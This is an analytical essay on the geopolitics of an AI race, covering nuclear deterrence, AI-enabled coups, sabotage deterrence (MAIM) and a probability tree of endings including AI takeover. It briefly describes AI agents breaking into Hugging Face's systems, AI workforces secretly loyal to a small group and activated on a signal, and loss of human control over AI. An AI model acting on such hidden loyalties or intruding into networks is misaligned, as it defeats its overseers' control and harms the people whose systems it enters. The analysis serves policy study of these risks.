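The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any lead in AI would be decisive against a country with well-protected nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but the United States cannot safely invade it or make it give up its weapons.

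Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, in which strength and skill decide the outcome. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. AI could make a country much stronger and more skilled, but a government fighting for its survival would still be willing to accept more risk than a rival that only wanted to dominate it.

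To escape this, the leader would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, or stop nearly all of them from arriving. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rival has 300 weapons and the leader has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is only 5%, and on average three survive. At 99.9% for each weapon, the chance of destroying them all rises to 74%, which still leaves about a one in four risk of losing a city. The leader could not test the plan in advance, so it would have trouble knowing whether its true figure was 99.9% or 99%.

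The defender also has cheap ways to make an attack harder. It can use decoys, choose routes at random, keep bombers in the air, and isolate its command systems from outside networks. If AI made the oceans transparent, Russia and China could move submarines into Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai. A country facing near-perfect missile defences could smuggle bombs across the border instead. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it is concerned about American missile defence.

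Fearon concedes some exceptions. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people who run a country's nuclear forces, though he considers this fanciful. He refuses to assume that superintelligence can do anything physics allows, because no policy could protect against such a system. This is a fair rule for discussing policy, but a weak reason to believe that superintelligence would lack a particular ability.

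Many of his countermeasures also take time. Moving existing submarines takes days, but building new kinds of weapons takes years, and a laggard that does not know how far ahead the leader is may not start at all. Nuclear deterrence is therefore least safe when AI progress is both fast and secret.

Deterrence also only protects what a government would risk nuclear war to keep. A leader could still win trade disputes, break into its rivals' networks or seize territory of minor importance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would call an overwhelming advantage of this kind "subnuclear dominance". It is much easier to reach than a decisive strategic advantage, and a leader could mistake one for the other.

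### Theft, factories and slow adoption

A lagging project could plausibly keep up by stealing from the leader. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. Very strict security could protect a project better, but it would be expensive, deter talented people from joining, and concentrate the work in a few places that are easier to attack.

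Slow adoption also holds the leader back. Fearon gives the example of an AI with a brilliant idea for drone swarms. Someone still has to build the factories, organise production and settle thousands of small decisions, and then the armed forces have to learn to use the drones. Conflicting interests inside governments slow this down, and a clever plan does not remove them. He therefore suspects that the biggest military gains from AGI may go to whichever country best reforms its defence industry.

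Getting chips and electricity also takes time. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition in the United States stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. They also expect feedback through the wider economy to be slower than feedback through algorithms, because companies must earn money and build things.

These objections do not hold equally well in an intelligence explosion.

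| Objection | If progress is steady | In an intelligence explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear forces survive | Strong, because rivals have years to adapt | Strong against new hardware, weaker against attacks on networks and people |
| Rivals steal the leader's models | Strong, because a stolen model stays useful | Weak unless thieves have enough chips and keep getting in |
| Progress spreads to other countries | Strong | Weak, because the leader improves faster than others can adopt |
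| The leader's army and industry adapt slowly | Strong | Strong at first, weaker as AI takes over more of the work |
| Factories and energy take time | Strong | Strong for months, perhaps for years |

The weakest objections to the idea that a lead would be decisive assume that rivals can keep up. In *AI 2027*, a rival that steals the leader's model has about a seventh of the leader's computing power, so it can run only a seventh as many copies. That matters a lot when the copies do the research. The strongest objections concern physical obstacles, because even a superintelligence has to wait for concrete to set and machines to arrive. AI could shorten the wait by designing better factories and running robots, but it would have to build the first ones with existing equipment.

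An intelligence explosion could leave the leader with far better software than its rivals but similar weapons. If its lead is four months and new weapons take two years, its rivals will have their own superintelligence long before the weapons are ready. The lead would then be decisive only if the leader could stop them from catching up, most plausibly by sabotaging their AI projects with cyberattacks without provoking a nuclear response. Rivals may fear such sabotage, which gives them a reason to act early.

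A lead of a few months is unlikely to be decisive against a country with well-hidden nuclear weapons. Such a lead becomes more dangerous if each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, if the laggard cannot get enough chips, and if AI becomes much better at attacking networks than at defending them. A lead of several years could more plausibly be decisive, because the leader could rebuild its industry and armed forces before anyone caught up.

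### Who would hold the power inside the winning side

If "America wins" the race, the power could go to the President, the army, a company or a few engineers. Katzke and Futerman see a danger to the winner's own citizens, and it may come before any danger to other states. Courts, legislatures and voters have no nuclear weapons to deter whoever controls the AI, so a lead far too small to overpower China could be enough to overpower the institutions of the country that holds it.

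Coups usually need many people to cooperate, and soldiers and officials can refuse, but AI could replace them. Fearon cites *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), in which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI projects could create an AI workforce loyal only to them. That loyalty could be hard to detect, and the workforce might control armies of robots and drones.

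| Who takes power | How | What could stop them |
|---|---|---|
| A company | Its AI becomes too powerful for the state to seize | A government that notices in time |
| A head of state | Loyal AI replaces the soldiers and officials who could refuse | Courts, legislators and rivals with comparable AI |
| A small group inside a project | They hide a loyalty to themselves in systems that others rely on | Independent tests and shared control over training |

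A company has the most difficult route to dominance. It depends on its government for protection and on the surrounding country for electricity, and the government can send in the police. The company would have to become stronger than the state before officials understood what it had. Secrecy makes this easier, since officials who judge a company by its released products would underestimate it. But a government takeover of the project would only move the power to the government, whose leader already has an army.

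The small group is harder to rule out, because it would not need to fight anyone at first. Its members could wait until the government and the army depended on systems they had trained to be secretly loyal to them. Such a loyalty is in effect misalignment planted on purpose, so outside evaluators who look for secret behaviour could help to find it. The evaluators would need access to the training process, since a system could behave normally until the group signalled it to act.

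Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence should follow moral or constitutional principles even when its operators tell it not to, just as soldiers should refuse illegal orders. This would make a coup harder, but if the system's principles were wrong, its operators might be unable to correct them. It might be safer to require several institutions to agree before anyone could change the system or use its most dangerous abilities, though a government in a race would find that slow.

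They also doubt that liberal democracy could control such a concentrated source of power. If it could not, the best available result would be "enlightened despotism", which would defeat the purpose of racing to defend democracy. Racing makes the problem worse because the work has to be fast and secret, with little public input. Cunningham and colleagues likewise warn that a sudden acceleration could give political elites a temporary surge of power, which they could use to capture institutions that had not yet adapted.

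The argument is strongest if one project is far ahead of all others in its own country. At present several American companies have similarly capable AI, so no chief executive or president has exclusive use of the best systems. Merging the companies into one national project, as some supporters of a Manhattan Project for AI would like, might help the United States stay ahead of China but would remove that check on their power.

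If a ruler seized power at home while foreign rivals kept their nuclear weapons, this would not strictly be winner dominance, because the rivals could still check the ruler. That would make little difference to the people living under the ruler. Assessing only the balance between states would miss such a seizure of power, so it is also worth asking how many people could use the most capable system without anyone else's permission.

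### Countries outside the race

Most governments will have no superintelligence of their own and will have to live with whoever does. Amadori and colleagues call the strategy of backing one superpower and hoping it wins the "Vassal's Wager". The strategy succeeds only if several things all go right, and each one lowers the odds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the superpower has a 60% chance of winning the race, an 80% chance of avoiding a major war on the way, an 80% chance of keeping control of its AI, and a 70% chance of respecting its ally afterwards. The strategy then has about a 27% chance of success. Even a superpower that treated its ally well at first could stop doing so later.

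Countries would not obviously be better off without a patron. Amadori and colleagues see hardly any alternative to having one, but their pessimism depends on the winner gaining a decisive advantage. If Fearon is right, Britain and France would remain very dangerous to invade however good their rivals' AI became, while Germany and Japan would still depend on an American promise of protection. Countries without nuclear weapons would then have a reason to want them, and Fearon thinks AGI might make the weapons easier to acquire.

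Slower progress would bring different problems. Amadori and colleagues expect middle powers to lose diplomatic influence if foreign companies automate large parts of their economies. They also think democracies are especially vulnerable to mass manipulation by persuasive AI. But slower progress would also give middle powers time to adopt AI, which they could use well without having invented it.

Some countries also control things the racers need. An intelligence explosion would still need chips, which gives Taiwan bargaining power but also puts it at greater risk of attack. Other middle powers have less to offer individually and would probably have to bargain as a group. They would need to do so early, because a superpower with a decisive advantage could take what it needed without their agreement.

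## Judging whether the contest would turn into war

A laggard that expects the leader to dominate it has a reason to attack while it still has a chance of winning. But war is wasteful, and both sides would usually do better to divide peacefully whatever they would have fought over. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach such a deal. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which the leader can promise to treat the laggard well, but nothing forces it to keep its word once it is much stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that a large, fast shift in power can cause war for this reason even if neither side is mistaken about the other. Fearon doubts, however, that a lead in AI could defeat nuclear weapons.

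### When attacking beats waiting

Suppose that two sides share a prize worth 1 a year, such as territory, trade and influence. The leader would win a war now with probability p and a war next year with probability p′, and the balance stays the same after that. The winner takes the whole prize for good, but the war permanently destroys a share d of it. Both sides value next year's prize at δ times this year's, so an undamaged prize is worth 1/(1 − δ) in total. Attacking now is worth this much to the laggard:

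(1 − p)(1 − d) / (1 − δ)

If the laggard waits, the most the leader can give it this year is the whole prize. From next year the leader could get p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) by fighting, so it will accept no less. The best deal the laggard can hope for is therefore worth

1 + δ(1 − p′(1 − d)) / (1 − δ)

Attacking beats even this deal when

δp′ − p > d / (1 − d)

Powell's general rule gives the same condition, that bargaining fails if the amount the rising side could secure by fighting grows from one period to the next by more than the total cost of a war.

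With p = 0.5, p′ = 0.95 and δ = 0.95, if war destroys 20% of the prize, attacking is worth 8 to the laggard and the best deal is worth about 5.6. If war destroys 40%, attacking is worth 6 and the deal about 9.2. Attacking is better only if war destroys less than about 29%. If war destroys half or more, the right side of the condition is at least 1. The left side can't exceed 1, so the best deal beats attacking whatever the values of p, p′ and δ.

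That result assumes that the leader, once strong, would take only as much as it had to. It could instead take everything that the laggard would not fight to keep. The laggard would then have only its own war value to look forward to, and it would attack when

δp′ − p > (1 − δ) × d / (1 − d)

With the same numbers, a laggard that doesn't expect the leader to share gains by attacking now unless war would destroy more than 89%. If war would destroy between 29% and 89%, peace depends on whether the laggard believes the leader will share.

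| Leader's chance of winning a war | Attack pays if war destroys less than this, with a generous leader | The same, with a greedy leader |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% to 95% in a year | 29% | 89% |
| Rises from 50% to 70% in a year | 14% | 77% |
| Rises from 80% to 95% in a year | 9% | 67% |
| Rises from 50% to 95% over nine years, 5 points a year | 2% | 31% |

The last row shows that fast gains in strength are more dangerous than slow ones, because a leader that gains strength all at once can offer the laggard only this year's prize instead of compensation every year. An intelligence explosion is dangerous partly because it could squeeze decades of gains into a year.

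The leader could try to make its promise more believable. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that the United States could give its AI a rule against helping to overthrow foreign governments, and require it to block the creation of any AI without that rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. He also points out that a leader might leave the laggard alone because crushing it would not be worthwhile.

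### The laggard's forecast

The laggard has to estimate p′ before the leader's AI exists. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, p′ will hardly rise and an attack would be a terrible mistake, but a government that thought otherwise might still attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its real abilities. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will have an overwhelming and lasting advantage.

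Disbelief in superintelligence may therefore be helping to prevent war. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to start a war over it. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, set out the variables that would push states towards a preventive attack. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, concludes from RAND's work that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He calls this a trap, because explaining AI's importance to officials could also frighten them. Secrecy is a poor solution, because a government that first learned about superintelligence during an intelligence explosion would have very little time to think.

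### If defeat means extinction

If a government believes that losing would mean the end of its country, it compares its chances of survival, and the share of wealth that a war destroys no longer matters by itself. In the example, attacking now gives the laggard a 50% chance of destruction. If it waits, there is a 95% chance that the leader will become able to destroy it, though the leader might not do so. Attacking is safer if the laggard thinks the chance that the leader would use that ability is above about 53%, since 0.95 × 0.53 is about 0.5.

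A war could also destroy the laggard even if it won. If half of all such wars ended in nuclear destruction for both sides, attacking would carry a 75% risk of destruction, and the laggard would need to be 79% sure that the leader had bad intentions to justify it. A laggard that believes defeat means extinction is therefore much more likely to attack a rival without nuclear weapons, but the belief has a weaker effect when both sides have them.

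In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that the leader's AI threatens rivals whether the leader controls it or loses control of it. A laggard that trusted the leader's intentions might therefore still attack, because it doubted that the leader's engineers could keep the AI under control.

Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power to stop it from doing something that looks harmless. But they think either might still risk war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this is most likely if the rival's AI is visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

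### If the attack can stay small

The laggard does not have to invade anyone to stop a rival's AI. Suppose that the two sides will eventually divide the prize in proportion to their military strength, so waiting leaves the laggard with 5%. A full war that destroys 95% of the prize would leave it with 2.5% on average, so it would not start one. Now suppose it can sabotage the leader's project, with a 40% chance of keeping the two sides equal and a 10% chance of setting off the full war. The laggard's average share is then

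0.1 × 2.5% + 0.9 × (0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5%) = 21%

Sabotage is far better than waiting, although it fails more often than it succeeds, and it stays better until the chance of escalation approaches 90%. A government that considers nuclear war much worse than losing everything would rule out sabotage at a much lower chance of escalation. But a state could rationally attack a rival's AI project when it would never attack the rival's country.

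### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes to turn this temptation into deterrence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished. They think states are already in this position, and that governments should keep the standoff stable until they can agree on something better.

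The threatened attacks escalate from spying on developers' messages and devices to covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run or making chips fail more often, and then to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Physical strikes on the same targets come next, though Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think governments will probably not need them. At the highest level, states threaten targets unrelated to AI.

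The threat of sabotage can deter states only if their AI projects stay vulnerable. A state could bury its data centres, but *Superintelligence Strategy* estimates that this would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a rival could sabotage the site before it opened. The paper proposes that states agree not to try, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences. It also proposes building large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people, and letting inspectors check whether a project is dangerous or just an ordinary AI service. The inspectors could be AI systems that report only whether a site breaks the rules, without revealing its secrets.

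MAIM is only partly like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state using MAIM threatens to stop a rival's project before it has harmed anyone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, and argue that it doesn't need to match the conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. The logic also applies whichever country is ahead. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the proposal's supporters ask readers to imagine how the United States would respond if Beijing took the lead and came close to AI that improves itself.

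### Where the red line would be

A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves a little at a time. If the United States approaches superintelligence gradually, there may be no single step that China could call unacceptable. Wildeford and Delaney call this a "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without any people.

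David Abecassis thinks this would be far too late. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, he warns that such a project might gain a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. An earlier line would be hard to draw, because a model that gets better at programming also gets better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and a foreign government would know even less. A model's abilities can also keep growing after training.

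Hendrycks and Khoja reply that, in most projections, fully automated research would take months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that a vague line can deter rivals. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could draw a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian pilots, who fly more carefully near NATO countries because they do not know exactly what would get them shot down.

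Vague lines work in these examples because the other side can easily stay well away from them. Russia can send fewer jets, but an AI company's ordinary work brings it closer to the line every month. Nobody has said whether a rival should object when AI does 26% of a company's research, as Anthropic reports, or only at 60% or 95%. The reply is more convincing if governments regularly discuss what worries them, which Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend.

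### How visibility changes the chance of attack

Data centres are large and hot, so satellites can find them, but the models running inside are much harder to judge. Wildeford and Delaney expect that developers could hide projects underground or spread training over many sites. MIRI adds that the proposal is circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, but a state needs inspections to tell when to carry out the threat.

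Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence more dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, and spying can give states some initial information, since they consider security at most AI laboratories very lax. But it doesn't follow that a state with poor information should be ready to sabotage its rivals.

Better information can make an attack more or less likely, depending on how frightened the laggard is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one project in ten is about to give its owner a decisive lead. The laggard's spies raise an alarm about 80% of those projects and about 20% of the harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the danger is real is 31%. If inspections cut false alarms to 2% of harmless projects, that chance rises to 82%.

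| Laggard attacks when it is at least this sure | Share of projects attacked without inspections | With inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 25% sure | 26%, mostly harmless ones | 10%, mostly dangerous ones |
| 50% sure | None | 10%, mostly dangerous ones |

Inspections prevent many mistaken attacks by a nervous laggard. They are also supposed to deter the leader from starting a dangerous project, because the leader knows its rival would see it. If the leader starts one anyway, inspections make an attack more likely, because they give a cautious laggard the confidence to strike.

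The speed of progress also affects whether the laggard sees the threat in time. Delaney expects an attack to be most likely at middling speeds. If AI improves within weeks, the laggard may notice too late, and if it improves over decades, no one gains a decisive lead. An intelligence explosion lasting months or years would frighten the laggard and still leave it time to act. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that a long, murky period before AGI is the main danger, so faster and more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed itself makes companies and countries careless. Kreps's argument also depends on the racers being open, and they have strong reasons to be secretive.

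### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Losing a data centre is expensive, but its owner can rebuild it or move the work elsewhere. MIRI notes that developers watch training closely, so they could notice tampering and return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably destroyed only 11% of those it could have reached. In tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, China and the United States regularly sabotage each other's projects, which slows both projects but stops neither.

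Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise a more basic problem with threatening to sabotage a state's AI project. The state loses the project whether it gives up or is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than stopping its AI, which would move the contest closer to ordinary war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a determined rival. The rival has to spend money protecting its data centres, which leaves less for research. If its opponents say that automated research worries them most, it may choose a slower method. And if it keeps going through several rounds of sabotage, everyone learns how far it is willing to go.

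The objection is strong against MAIM as deterrence but weaker against sabotage as a tactic. If Amodei is right about how short the American lead is, a six-month delay could remove much of it, and a laggard might think that well worth an attack. The leader would have the same incentive to slow the laggard, and the result could be the long mutual sabotage seen in the tabletop exercises. Delaney mentions an easier tactic, in which China hides malicious code in an American system or merely claims to have done so. The United States might then be afraid to use its own AI for military work.

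### Whether sabotage would stay limited

A 2018 American policy document said that the United States might answer a damaging enough cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China could risk nuclear war even by only hacking an American data centre, and that a missile attack would be riskier. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and the United States might treat a Chinese threat as a bluff.

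Governments today also see training an AI system as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that trying to dominate everyone with superintelligence is the coercive act, so sabotage is self-defence. They expect attitudes to change as officials learn more, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. Attitudes may well change, but the danger of escalation depends on what the attacked government thinks at the time of the attack. If it still regards the project as ordinary business, it will see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

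The escalation ladder is meant to make war less likely, since small attacks give both sides time to negotiate before large ones. It could make war more likely if the early attacks do so little damage that the leader in the race decides it can carry on. Putting data centres in remote places reduces the number of people a strike would kill, but the machines in them may also run banks, hospitals or armed forces, so a strike could do far more harm than the attacker intended.

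Delaney estimates the probability of each step, taking China as the laggard. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect a sole American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would attack enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates give MAIM about a 25% chance of working as its inventors expect. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States refuses to back down. Not every such confrontation would become a major war, but 17% is a high chance of coming that close to one. These are one researcher's guesses, and he expects the steps to influence one another. For example, China may be less willing to attack if it thinks the United States would hit back.

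Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats. In the attack condition, assurance persuades the laggard that the leader would be generous, and resilience lowers p′ by making it harder for the leader to overpower anyone.

### Sabotage as a game

In the RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, but both do worse if both sabotage than if neither does. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Sabotage earns a side 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival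 sabotages, so both sabotage and get 1 each.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, repeated rounds, and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the contest less stable. The effect of repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition usually helps rivals cooperate by letting them punish cheating later. One possible reason is that a side that might win for good first has little to fear from later punishment.

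Cooperation becomes possible in Root's last model, which adds dangers that both sides share, such as misuse and misaligned AI. If each side in the example loses 2 from these dangers unless both hold back, sabotaging a restrained rival earns 2 instead of 3, so mutual restraint can last. But against a rival that is already sabotaging, holding back earns −2 and sabotage earns −1, so mutual sabotage can also last. Each side's choice depends on what it expects from the other. This fits Tan's finding that a shared disaster gives a side no reason to hold back when its rival will go ahead anyway.

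The games have the two governments choose their actions, which leaves out the ways in which they could end up fighting by mistake.

### Wars that nobody chooses

Two sides can go to war because each expects to win. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the prize and each side thinks it has a 70% chance of victory. Each expects to get 56% of the original prize by fighting, and no peaceful division can give both sides that much. If each put its chances at 60%, each would expect 48%, and they could still make a deal. Rendall and colleagues think AI will make such misjudgements more likely, because it is hard to measure what a rival's systems can do. A side could enter a crisis overconfident because a secret cyberattack had already disabled some of its defences.

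Decisions may also speed up. Rendall and colleagues expect a race to bring more automated weapons, and leaders in a crisis would face huge streams of AI-generated information with little time to check it. Some of it could be fake, perhaps sent by a third country that wanted the crisis to get worse. A country that believed, even wrongly, that the other side could destroy most of its missiles would be more inclined to launch early.

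Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but it is less clear that every nuclear power would. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system partly automated the decision to retaliate. AI might reason more calmly than a frightened general, but the strategist Kenneth Payne, cited by Rendall and colleagues, thinks an AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Adversaries can also trick current AI systems with carefully designed inputs. People may trust the systems too much, so requiring a person to approve every launch offers less protection if that person has two minutes and only the machine's advice.

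A crisis over Taiwan could start for reasons unrelated to AI. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that treating AI as a contest with one winner raises the risk of conflict between the United States and China, including over Taiwan. American developers depend on the island's chips, so a war there would hurt the leading American AI projects more than their Chinese rivals. This would give a Chinese government worried about American AI another reason to fight. Delaney adds that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once fighting over Taiwan had started. Attacks on AI projects could therefore suddenly become more likely, even if neither side's AI had changed.

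AI agents could also cause an incident by themselves. Wildeford and Delaney ask whom a country should punish when "an autonomous swarm with no clear operator" attacks it. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese military network instead, Beijing would have had to decide whether an American company had made a mistake or the United States had attacked, and it might not have believed a truthful explanation.

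MAIM could make such an incident harder to explain, because each side would expect hidden sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang note that training runs often go wrong in unpredictable ways, which makes sabotage easier to hide. An ordinary fault could therefore also look like sabotage. A laboratory that lost a month of work to a software error during a tense period might blame a rival, and its government might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Direct communication lines between the two governments would help if each could check what the other said.

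### Close races and lopsided ones

Whether a laggard would deliberately attack depends less on the present gap than on how that gap is likely to change. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article points out that a laggard has little reason to sabotage a rival whose lead will reliably stay small. It can copy, steal or follow a few months behind. But if AI is about to accelerate its own progress, a four-month lead could soon make the leader several times as capable as the laggard. A close race is then dangerous, because the laggard is still strong enough to fight and has a lot to lose by waiting.

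A lopsided race is often safer, because the attack condition is harder to meet when the leader would probably win a war already, and a very weak laggard can do little about the leader's advantage. The exception is a country that is far behind in AI but has a large nuclear arsenal. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Delaney also thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack AI projects, because Russia can't compete by building its own.

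| Race | Progress is steady | Progress is about to accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| Close in AI and in military strength | Deliberate attack unlikely, and accidents are the main worry | Deliberate attack and accidents both likely |
| Laggard far behind in AI but heavily armed | Some danger, growing as it loses hope of catching up | Deliberate attack most likely |
| Laggard far behind in both | War unlikely | War still unlikely, but dominance much likelier |

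Close races produce more accidental dangers, because both sides hurry and each can believe that it is ahead. Widening the gap may reduce the chance of war if those dangers outweigh the risk of a deliberate attack, but it is more likely to increase that chance if the laggard is well armed and already afraid.

By late 2026 the United States and China were close in AI, and Chinese officials had shown little sign of expecting an American superintelligence to end China's independence. A deliberate Chinese attack on American AI therefore looked unlikely, and an accident or a crisis over Taiwan looked more dangerous. This assessment could change quickly if AI progress accelerated again or if Chinese leaders began to say that China could no longer catch up.

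## Combining the judgments into odds for each ending

A forecaster has to turn the judgments about the gap, the lost safety, the strength of the lead and the laggard's fear into odds for each ending. These odds depend on one another, because a war would stop some races before anyone lost control of AI.

### Three accounts of how the endings fit together

Katzke and Futerman, who treat the dangers as successive barriers, assume that superintelligence would overpower any army, and that governments know this and put survival first. They then find only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. The leader's nuclear-armed rivals could be unaware of what superintelligence would do, but then the leader would have no reason to race them. The leader could hide its project, which they think unlikely because it would need so much electricity and so many chips and people. Or the rivals could expect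 to win, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. On these assumptions, a low chance of war therefore comes with a high chance of losing control.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* treats takeover, dominance and war as alternative endings. Amadori and colleagues assume that one factor, how good a country's best AI is at AI research, will determine everything else, so the leader's advantage can only grow. Whether war breaks out before the leader finishes its AI depends on whether the laggards can watch the leader's research or predict its course. If they can, they will eventually realise that they must attack or lose for good. If they can't, the leader finishes its AI and then either dominates everyone or loses control of it.

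Rendall and colleagues list three dangers without ranking them: being overtaken by a rival, starting a war, and losing control of AI. They assume less than the others and doubt that anyone can predict the result, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond.

| Account | How the dangers combine | What it assumes | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
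| Katzke and Futerman | As barriers in a row | A decisive weapon and well-informed, rational governments | Wars by mistake, and how likely loss of control is |
| Amadori and colleagues | As alternatives, with war if laggards can see the leader's progress | One factor decides everything, and no agreement stops the race | Much detail on what happens if AI progress stalls |
| Rendall and colleagues | As a list | The superpowers both have an interest in avoiding a race | An order, and all but a passing mention of dictatorship inside the winning country |

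In the first two accounts, coexistence requires either an agreement or AI that never becomes decisive. Someone who isn't sure whether a lead would be decisive needs a method that doesn't assume an answer.

### A tree with three questions

A probability tree can combine the barriers and the alternatives. It follows the order in which a race would meet the dangers, and each branch leads to a different ending. Using it means estimating three chances:

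1. The chance that someone attacks and the race ends in an uncontrolled war (a).
2. If there is no such war, the chance that people permanently lose control of AI (c).
3. If people keep control, the chance that the lead becomes decisive (d).

If none of these happens, the race ends in coexistence. The odds are then

war = a

takeover = (1 − a) × c

dominance = (1 − a) × (1 − c) × d

coexistence = (1 − a) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

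All the figures in the next table are invented. In the small-gap race, the leader has little time for safety, but its rival isn't very frightened. In the large-gap race, the leader has time to be careful, its well-armed rival is more frightened, and the lead is more likely to be decisive.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Input: attack that leads to war | 5% | 20% |
| Input: loss of control, if no war | 40% | 20% |
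| Input: decisive lead, if control holds | 30% | 70% |
| Ending: war | 5% | 20% |
| Ending: takeover | 38% | 16% |
| Ending: dominance | 17% | 45% |
| Ending: coexistence | 40% | 19% |

With a small gap, 95% of races avoid war. People lose control in 40% of those, which is 38% of all races. That leaves 57% of all races, and 30% of those end in dominance, or about 17% of the total.

Widening the gap lowers the chance of takeover by 22 percentage points, but raises the chance of war by 15 and of dominance by 28. The total chance of a bad ending rises from 60% to 81%, so the large gap is safer only if you count takeover alone. Part of the rise in dominance comes from the leader's greater care. If people lost control as often as in the small-gap race, the chance of dominance would be 34% instead of 45%, because fewer races would reach the last question.

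Leaving out a branch raises the odds of the others. The race Tan describes, for example, can end only with a winner or with shared ruin. Removing war from the large-gap race would raise the odds of takeover to 20% and of dominance to 56%.

The tree also has no separate branch for Katzke and Futerman's last barrier, the loss of democracy inside the winning country. It counts a seizure of power there as coexistence if foreign rivals can still check the new ruler. The coexistence branch is easy to split. If a seizure of power had a 15% chance within that branch of the small-gap race, 6 of its 40 points would go to a new dictatorship in the leading country.

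### Which input matters most

One test is to raise each input by 10 percentage points and see how far coexistence falls.

| Input raised by 10 points | Fall in coexistence, small gap | Fall in coexistence, large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 4.2 points | 2.4 points |
| Loss of control | 6.7 points | 2.4 points |
| Decisive lead | 5.7 points | 6.4 points |

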